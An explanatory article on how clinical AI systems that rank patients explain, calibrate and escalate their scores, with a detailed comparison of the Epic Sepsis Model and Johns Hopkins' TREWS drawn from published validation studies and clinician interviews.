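# Explaining, scoring and escalating cases in clinical AI: how systems that rank patients justify their choices, and whether clinicians rely on them appropriately

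## How clinical AI ranks cases, and what explanation, confidence and escalation mean

Hospitals and clinics usually have more patients, scans and messages waiting than staff can look at straight away, so someone has to decide the order in which clinicians should attend to them. This is called prioritisation, or triage when staff do it on a patient's arrival or first contact. Nurses and doctors have long done this work with judgement and paper charts. Many hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of it. This software learns from past records which cases ended badly, and estimates how likely a new case is to end badly too.

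Clinical AI systems that rank cases monitor ward patients for deterioration, help to triage emergency arrivals, move suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's queue and select mammograms for extra readers. People who work with these systems or regulate them tend to ask for a reason for each high ranking, probabilities that match what happens to patients, and interruptions only when they are justified. The terms for these demands are easy to confuse, but the example of a single patient can introduce most of them.

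### One patient, one night

A fictional 71-year-old woman is on an ordinary surgical ward two days after bowel surgery. The software monitoring her follows the design of eCARTv5, an early-warning model that Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*.

At two in the morning a nurse takes a patient's observations. The patient's breathing rate has risen from 18 to 24 a minute, her systolic blood pressure has dropped from 128 to 104, and she needs a little more oxygen than she did at midnight. The nurse enters the figures in the electronic record, and eCARTv5 recalculates with each new entry. It uses 97 inputs, including age, vital signs, blood results, nurses' written assessments, the time of day and recent trends. If a value is missing, the software uses the last one recorded, but it drops blood gas and lactate results after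 24 hours because those values change fast and doctors tend to order the tests only for patients who are already getting worse.

eCARTv5 estimates the probability that a patient will die on the ward or move to intensive care within the next 24 hours. This is a risk score, a number expressing how likely a stated outcome is. eCARTv5 rescales the probability to run from 0 to 100 for display, so a 94 on the screen does not mean a 94% chance of death or transfer.

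Her score at two o'clock is 94. A threshold is the score at which a system acts, and Churpek and colleagues use thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. The right threshold depends on how the harm of a missed case compares with that of a false alarm. On this ward, passing 93 moves a patient up a list on the staff-room screen and prompts the nurse to repeat the observations sooner. At three o'clock her breathing rate is 28, her score reaches 97, and the system alerts the on-call doctor by phone.

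Escalation means passing a case to a human, involving a more senior or additional person, or interrupting someone about the case. It often happens in steps. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (2024) describes a deterioration system used in two Australian hospitals that turns vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. As the score rises, the required response goes from more frequent observations to an immediate call for the medical emergency team.

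Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, built a ranking model after junior doctors on night shifts described a constant stream of alerts and no easy way to choose among them. Blythe and colleagues criticise alert thresholds because two very similar patients can fall on either side of one and get different treatment. With a ranked list, the doctor starts at the top and works down as time allows. But a list doesn't interrupt anyone, so noticing a patient who suddenly worsens depends on someone looking at the screen.

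Our doctor glances at the reasons on the display, goes to the bedside, and either accepts the alert and calls for help or overrides it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that an override proves little by itself, because the alert may have been a duplicate or the clinician may have known of an exception. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding becomes automatic when many alerts are useless, so that clinicians override true warnings along with false ones. This is called alert fatigue, and it is why a system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that turn out to be true, matters so much on a busy ward.

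### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients who have an outcome above those who don't. A score can do this perfectly and still give every patient the wrong risk estimate. The usual measure of discrimination is the c statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If the outcome is deterioration, the c statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ranking would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

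Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% have the outcome. The table below gives made-up figures for 2,000 patients, in ten bands of 200.

| Risk band | Stated risk | Deteriorations the stated risk implies | Deteriorations that occurred | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 | 1 | 0.5% |
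| 2 | 2% | 4 | 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 6 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 8 | 4 | 2% |
| 5 | 6% | 12 | 6 | 3% |
| 6 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 5% |
| 7 | 16% | 32 | 16 | 8% |
| 8 | 30% | 60 | 30 | 15% |
| 9 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| 10 | 80% | 160 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 20.2% | 404 | 202 | 10.1% |

The ranking is good. Each band in the table fared worse than the one above it, and the c statistic is about 0.84, counting pairs within a band as half. But every stated risk is double the true one. Halving them all would make calibration perfect without changing the ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though women at extreme risk then fall below the threshold for major surgery.

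How much the doubling matters depends on how the ward uses the score. If a doctor uses it only to work down a list, the doubling doesn't change the order, which Blythe and colleagues count as a merit of ranking. This holds only if the error is the same for all patients. If a model doubled the estimated risk of surgical patients but got medical patients right, the surgical patients would rank too high on a shared list.

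The error matters as soon as the hospital sets an alert threshold. Suppose it wants a doctor at the bedside of everyone whose risk is at least 20%. The stated risks would trigger alerts for the 600 patients in bands 8, 9 and 10, but only the 400 in bands 9 and 10 have an observed risk that high. The other 200 alerts would be for patients whose risk is 15%. If the score instead understated risk by half, band 9 would get no alerts, and no doctor would be sent to the 50 patients in it who deteriorate. Wrong estimates can mislead patients as well as staff. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of couples who start fertility treatment with false hope because their chance of success was overestimated.

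That 2019 paper traces poor calibration to several sources. Developers may have built the model where the disease was common and sold it where the disease is rare. Referral patterns and treatments change over the years. A model that is too flexible for its data can also learn noise, which makes it overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. Checks of calibration also differ in strictness. The weakest compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others. A comparison across the whole range of risk, as in the table, is stronger. The paper calls agreement for every possible combination of patient characteristics utopian. A claim that a score is "calibrated" is therefore always a claim about some group of patients.

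### Risk and confidence

A confidence score expresses how likely the system's answer is to be right. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) lists the outcome a model predicts, such as a disease risk, separately from the model's confidence in that prediction. The two are easy to confuse because both appear as percentages.

Suppose our patient's score is based on a 30% probability of deterioration. If the software must give a yes-or-no answer and picks the likelier one, it will answer "no deterioration" with 70% confidence. The 30% risk and the 70% confidence come from the same calculation. The man in the next bed, who is doing well, has a 2% risk and so gets a "no" with 98% confidence. A doctor who mistook that 98% for a risk would go to the wrong patient first.

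Acting on the most likely answer can be a mistake. A patient with a 30% chance of death or intensive care warrants a visit, even though they will probably avoid both. The title of *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) refers to this distinction between the most likely outcome and the risk. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes a model that gives a bone marrow cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor B-cell. If the report includes only the words "plasma cell", the doctor won't know how uncertain the classification was.

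The risk estimate itself is also uncertain. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a head-injury model that gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of a poor outcome, with an interval from about 48% to 69%. The interval indicates how much the estimate might change if developers had built the model on a different sample of patients. Everything in that range counts as high risk, but an interval from 8% to 89% would have made the estimate of doubtful use. An interval that crosses a threshold is a reason to find out more before acting. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, sort patients into four groups by whether their risk and certainty are high or low. A high-risk patient may need a repeat test if certainty is low, but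 needs a clinical team if it is high.

A model's confidence needs calibrating, just as its risk estimates do. Health Education England, the body then responsible for training National Health Service staff, gives the example of an algorithm that is "80 per cent certain" but correct only 70% of the time. Confidence can also be high but meaningless when a case is unlike anything in the training data, such as when a tumour detector is given a chest X-ray of a patient who has had part of a lung removed, but was trained without any such X-rays. Some products flag these outliers. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that uncertainty estimates would let a model abstain when it is unsure. Deferral is a form of escalation in which the AI gives no answer and the case goes to a human because the human is likely to do better.

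### Kinds of explanation

In hospital software, an explanation is broadly anything the user sees as the reason for an output. For the woman on the surgical ward, it might be a list of factors such as breathing rate, oxygen and blood pressure, each with a bar showing how far it raised or lowered her score. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) call this an attribution explanation and describe two other types. A rule gives conditions that are sufficient for the result. For example, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92 might make her high-risk almost regardless of her other data. A counterfactual gives a small change in her data that would bring the score below the threshold. All three concern a single patient, and software generates them after developers have finished the model.

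For scans, the equivalent of the factor list is a heat map, which colours the regions that counted most towards the result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) therefore groups heat maps with feature-importance overlays. Other systems show earlier patients with similar features, an approach that *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* describes for medical imaging. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can read notes and write a paragraph giving reasons for its answer.

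These explanations all concern the score, not why the patient is ill. Blythe and colleagues caution against reading their model as evidence that a systolic pressure above 200 is protective, whatever the fitted curve looks like. An example counterfactual from Brown and colleagues includes a lower amount of delivered oxygen. Turning down a struggling patient's oxygen might well improve her score, but it could seriously harm her.

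An explanation may also fail to reflect how the system produced its score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers, and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the program worked. Better decisions therefore do not establish that an explanation is faithful, and asking doctors whether the reasons look sensible measures only plausibility.

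We can test an explanation by changing the input and running the model again. If the breathing rate drove our patient's score to 97, resetting the rate to 16 should lower the score. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some of these tests, since any readable account of a complex model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. That seems right, but a method can still fail by that standard. In an example from Health Education England, a heat map for collapsed lung highlights the same regions in most patients, whether or not they have the condition.

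Faithful explanations can also look odd. eCARTv5 uses the time of day as an input, but no doctor would cite the hour as a reason for concern. Removing it from the list of factors would make the list more plausible, but less faithful wherever the time had affected the score.

Written reasons are the hardest kind of explanation to judge. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that LLMs' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can hide a model's use of unsupported evidence. A more modest requirement is a reasoning trail, a record of the evidence and steps behind a ranking that a clinician can check. If the written explanation mentions a lactate of 3.1 at 01:40, the doctor can look it up, which is worth doing whether or not the lactate drove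 the ranking.

### Trust, reliance and four outcomes

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Clinicians often show one without the other. A doctor who doubts an alert may still call the team because hospital policy requires it, and a colleague who trusts the system may be too busy to respond.

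Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Clinicians can follow or override the AI in either case, so there are four possible outcomes. Their names come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026).

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| AI is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

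Detrimental adherence is what people mean by automation bias, or over-reliance. Detrimental override is under-reliance.

An example shows why all four cells matter. If an AI's advice is right for 90 of 100 patients, a doctor who always follows it makes 90 correct decisions without exercising any judgement. A doctor who overrides ten recommendations at random can expect about 82 correct decisions, 81 from following good advice and one from overriding a mistake. A third doctor also overrides ten, but six of those are the AI's mistakes, so this doctor makes 92 correct decisions. Accuracy alone barely distinguishes the third doctor from the one who always follows the advice.

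*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance on AI. A doctor who agrees with the AI may have made the same decision without it, so most of the experiments reviewed record one decision before the advice and another after it. Researchers can then calculate two rates that are more informative than agreement: how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their decision when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

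Judging whether a system was right takes some care on a real ward. A patient who stays well doesn't disprove a 30% risk estimate, so the four outcomes apply to recommendations (call the team, or don't) and not to probabilities alone. And if the team arrives in time and the patient never needs intensive care, a correct alert will look like a false one in the records.

### Two grounds for trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two grounds for trusting an AI system. Trust is intrinsic when the user can follow how the system reached its output and finds the reasoning acceptable, as one might trust a doctor who cites respected studies. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's record of performance, like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

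Both intrinsic and extrinsic trust can fail. Intrinsic trust requires users to understand the system's true reasoning, so an unfaithful list of factors cannot supply it. Users also cannot gain it if they don't know what good reasoning would look like. Extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, and it holds only as far as the test patients resemble future patients. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also propose testing whether trust is warranted by making the model worse without telling users and seeing whether they trust it less. If they trust it just as much, something else was producing the trust, perhaps an attractive interface.

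Kelly argues in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026) that intelligible output gets clinicians to engage with a system, but that the decision to deploy it should rest on evidence that its probabilities match outcomes, that it performs consistently across groups of patients, and that it signals uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. Health Education England goes further and suggests that it may be safer to assume that individual predictions cannot be explained. That position is strong for images, where the heat maps are weakest, but harder to defend for a ward score when a doctor can look up each input.

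### Three questions for any system

The three demands turn into questions that anyone can put to a system that ranks patients.

Judging whether a system explains its score means asking what reason it shows the clinician, whether the clinician can check that reason against the record, and whether anyone has tested that the reason produced the score.

To check whether a system is calibrated, a hospital can compare the risk the system gave a group of its recent patients with the proportion who had the outcome. Any confidence the system displays needs the same kind of check.

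To judge whether a system escalates only when warranted, evaluators have to count both the unnecessary alerts and the patients who deteriorated without an alert. They also have to record what clinicians did when an alert arrived.

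## Two sepsis alerts compared: the Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which inflammation spreads through the body and organs begin to fail. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay, while CIDRAP gives a drop in survival of up to 8% per hour. But there is no reliable test for sepsis, according to *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), and its early signs, such as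 fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes.

Software that monitors every patient's record could help if it detects sepsis before the staff do. Two American systems have very different reputations for early detection. One, the Epic Sepsis Model, comes from Epic Systems, which had 42% of the US acute care market for electronic records in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the other, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS).

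### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked at 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It flagged 6,971 stays in total, of which 6,128 did not involve sepsis.

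| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a system flags, was 33% here (843 of 2,552). The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Among patients who weren't flagged, 5% had sepsis, so an alert was somewhat informative, but the difference is small for a system that flagged almost one stay in five.

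The positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients with sepsis, 6.6% in Michigan. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without sepsis who still get an alert, 6,128 out of 35,903, or 17%. With these values, the formula again gives 12%. Positive predictive value depends on prevalence, so a hospital can't assume that another hospital's figure will apply to its own patients. If the same model kept its sensitivity and false-positive rate, about 4% of its alerts would be true on a ward where 2% of patients had sepsis, and about 33% where 20% did.

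Doctors already knew about many of the 843 detected cases. Only 183 of them were patients who had not received timely antibiotics. The alert therefore flagged about 38 stays (6,971 divided by 183) for each patient with sepsis whose treatment it might have sped up.

Tech Brew (2021) reported Epic's objection that the Michigan team's scenario was hypothetical and lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before deployment. Tuning the threshold is a reasonable request, but a lower threshold would have caught more cases only by flagging even more patients, and a higher one would have missed more than two-thirds of the cases. The model's AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, was only 0.63. The Michigan team also found the model poorly calibrated.

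### How doctors' suspicions got into the score

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the same model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap to how Epic's developers had defined sepsis. They had identified cases from hospital bills and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. They had therefore trained the model to predict the cases clinicians recognised, at the time clinicians recognised them, and cases that clinicians missed could not lower its measured accuracy.

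The model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 12:00 and orders antibiotics at 12:10, and the score rises at 12:15 because of the order. If the patient's organ function then worsens enough to meet a formal definition of sepsis at 3:00, an evaluator who counts every score before 3:00 will credit the model with almost three hours' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. When the Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, the AUROC fell to 0.63.

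A second Michigan group, which included the computer scientist Jenna Wiens, measured this effect in 2024. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. According to Becker's Hospital Review, this fell to 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the model's performance before tests or treatment to a coin toss. Wiens suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' concern about sepsis. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model within different workflows and published evidence that it benefited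 patients.

That reply is partly right, because a late alert can still prompt a busy team to finish what one of its members has started. But a hospital that buys a sepsis prediction tool also expects it to warn clinicians before they suspect sepsis themselves.

### The newer Epic model

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

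| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
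| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version beat the first at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second also performed much better before doctors suspected sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. However, when Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. The second version may therefore have reduced the first's dependence on doctors' suspicions without eliminating it.

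The differences between sites matter to any hospital considering the model. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a 37 at Emory, and Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's threshold. MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alerts were true than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At Emory, the model ranked patients very well but gave a median of under two hours' warning. The model performed worst at the two sites that were each a single specialist referral hospital. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar finding for the first version across nine hospitals. That version performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to pick out among very sick patients.

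Some sepsis cases are missing from the table. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If those cases were counted as missed, the share caught there would drop from 60% to about 42%.

The last row of the table describes the alert burden better than the positive predictive value does. The positive predictive value counts each hospital visit once, at the first score above the threshold, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a nurse can see several alerts during one visit. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within 12 hours for only 3% to 5% of the scores above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises judging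 such models by patient-level validations, which can be based on the highest score of a patient's stay. Counting visits makes sense if an alert puts a patient on a watch list, since staff then need to assess only four to eight patients per case of sepsis. If an alert calls a doctor to the bedside immediately, the 12-hour figures are the relevant ones.

Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing them for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more likely to be correct.

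Testing a model while staff are using it can also make it look more accurate than it is. The four-system validation's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that persuades a doctor to order both can help turn a borderline patient into a confirmed case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so a large effect of this kind is less likely. They did not test whether using the model saves lives.

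Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools in a 2026 meta-analysis of 22 studies and 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in local customisation and was independently tested in the four-system validation.

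Epic is right that an average dominated by the old model is weak evidence about the new one, but many organisations still use the old one. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were using the first version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second. The four health systems in the validation had already customised the model to their own patients, so the wide differences between them remained despite customisation.

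Epic's score, like eCARTv5's, is not a percentage risk, as Dutta and colleagues point out. At their hospitals, a threshold of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms. Staff who read the score as a percentage would have ignored a 9, although about 11% of the patients who reached it had sepsis under the definition used to train the model.

### How TREWS works

The Johns Hopkins researchers developed TREWS from five years of records at three hospitals. Five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area were using it by 2019. Its inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, notes and past medicines, but the developers excluded antibiotics, so a doctor's antibiotic order can't raise the score as it could in Epic's first model.

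The team used the same model everywhere but chose a separate threshold for each hospital, one that would have caught 80% of the sepsis cases in its past records. TREWS also adjusts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis and suppresses alerts it classes as untrustworthy. (COMPOSER, another sepsis model, can abstain from making a prediction.) At one hospital, doctors asked for a further limit on alerts, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone.

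An alert appears as an icon in the clinician's patient list, with no pop-up window or pager message to interrupt their work. Clicking the icon opens a screen with the patient's measurements, the estimated likelihood of severe sepsis and death, and the treatments already under way. The doctor uses this screen to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. A nurse can screen the patient first and pass the alert on to a doctor if there are signs of new infection or confusion.

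Stars mark the measurements that most affected the score. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software replaces one measurement at a time with the population average, recalculates the risk, and stars the measurements whose replacement changed the risk most. The stars are therefore a partly faithful explanation, but they can mislead. If two measurements carry much the same information, replacing either one alone may barely change the risk, so neither gets a star even though together they strongly affected the score.

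### What clinicians did with the alerts

Because TREWS prompts clinicians to record a judgment on each alert, its developers could study how clinicians responded in ordinary work. Over about two years, the system screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, or 6.7%. It flagged 82% of the 9,805 visits that the researchers later classified as sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

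These response rates are high compared with the 6% to 45% that Henry and colleagues cite as typical for alert systems without dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary credits much of the difference to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped to design TREWS, but accepts that the systems also differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support. The two systems' rates also measure slightly different things, since acknowledging an alert is not quite the same as entering an evaluation.

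A high response rate does not show that the responses were right. The Johns Hopkins figures allow a rough check of whether they were, though the two numbers for dismissed alerts are rounded.

| | Sepsis by later criteria | No sepsis by later criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | about 2,200 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and about 25% of the others. Their judgement added a good deal, since roughly 27% of the alerts they evaluated were true, compared with 51% of those they confirmed. But they dismissed more than a quarter of the true alerts, which is under-reliance, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet the later criteria for sepsis.

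Automation bias may account for some of those 5,256 confirmations. Others may have been correct, since early antibiotics can prevent the organ damage that the criteria require. The criteria, which a computer applies to the records, are also sometimes wrong. The researchers could not measure whether TREWS led doctors to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

To be fairly sure that they were studying true alerts, the researchers looked at patients who went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics and whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts. They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked the key symptoms of sepsis, was younger, or was severely ill in a way that could hide sepsis. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts on evening and night shifts, even after the researchers accounted for the patient's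 condition. The researchers suggest that dismissing an alert may seem quicker than completing the page when the department is busy.

Doctors were most likely to dismiss the alert for unusual patients at night. An early-warning system is most useful in those cases, because a doctor would probably have noticed sepsis in a patient with textbook symptoms anyway.

Workload also affected whether clinicians responded in time. They were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had recently used TREWS were each about 22% more likely to respond in time. Experience may build confidence in the system, but clinicians who already liked it may also have used it more.

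### Earlier antibiotics and fewer deaths

Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins studied patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before their alert. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the median time to an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for those whose doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than for the rest. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports their finding that prompt confirmation was also associated with an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). These figures imply that roughly 18% of the comparison group died, compared with 14% of the patients with prompt confirmation.

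These results are encouraging, but they do not show what effect TREWS had, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. The researchers compared patients whose doctor agreed with the alert promptly to those whose doctor disagreed or responded late. A doctor who confirms sepsis will order antibiotics soon afterwards, whether the alert or the patient's appearance convinced them. The comparison may therefore largely measure the undisputed value of recognising sepsis.

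The groups probably differed in other ways too. The pattern of dismissals shows that severely ill patients and unusual cases were more likely to be in the comparison group, and those patients may do worse regardless of any alert. The researchers adjusted for severity and symptoms, but could adjust only for what the records contained. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that if an alert waited more than three hours, the care team may have been small or overwhelmed, which could have harmed the patient with or without TREWS.

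A randomised trial would avoid most of this by showing alerts for randomly chosen patients or wards and hiding them for the rest. The commentary on the two systems calls the Johns Hopkins study a trial, but the study grouped patients by how doctors responded to the alerts, not at random.

Honeyford and colleagues studied sepsis alerts at four National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the organisations that run English hospitals. These alerts apply simple rules to vital signs and don't learn from data. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at all four trusts after screening tools were introduced. Once the researchers had adjusted for existing trends and for changes in the patients and their admissions, only one trust had a statistically significant fall linked to the digital alert. This doesn't refute the TREWS result, which concerns a more sophisticated system, but it shows that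 when deaths fall after a hospital installs an alert, the alert may not be the cause.

Through interviews and observations, the NHS researchers also found that round-the-clock emergency outreach teams helped staff to use alerts well. It also helped if alerts were unobtrusive and didn't compete with several other alert systems. TREWS alerts are unobtrusive, and the hospital in the interview study had switched off its old sepsis alert when it introduced TREWS.

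### What made clinicians trust TREWS

Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. All of them preferred TREWS to the old alert, which had gone off repeatedly for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One doctor complained that the old alert prompted staff to reorder lactate every time they opened the chart.

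None of the 20 fully understood how TREWS worked. Some wrongly thought that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert did. Their limited understanding didn't deter them, and they didn't think that knowing the reasoning in an individual case would change their decisions. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning how its developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the doctor's own. Trust of this kind is mostly extrinsic, in the terms of the previous section.

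The stars seem to have played a small part, because clinicians had little time to explore features of this kind while treating patients. They cared much more about being able to check an alert at the bedside, and Henry and colleagues think that waiting for visible signs of organ trouble probably helped TREWS gain acceptance. However, an alert that waits until a doctor can verify it gives less warning, while an earlier one may seem wrong to the doctor. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested evidence from clinical trials, or the experience of dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

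Several of them worried about over-reliance. One had seen colleagues follow a tool's directions and stop assessing the patient. Others feared that regulators might use such systems to impose treatment when the doctor disagreed.

Twenty volunteers at one hospital can't establish what most clinicians think, and people aren't always good judges of what influences them. The developers ran both the interviews and the studies of TREWS in use. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system. Independent replication would be more useful than another study by the same group.

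### The 2026 clearance

On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Bayesian Health's commercial version of TREWS. FDA (2026) describes a test on 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. A computer first set aside visits with no sign of infection and organ dysfunction, and doctors reviewed the rest to decide which patients had sepsis.

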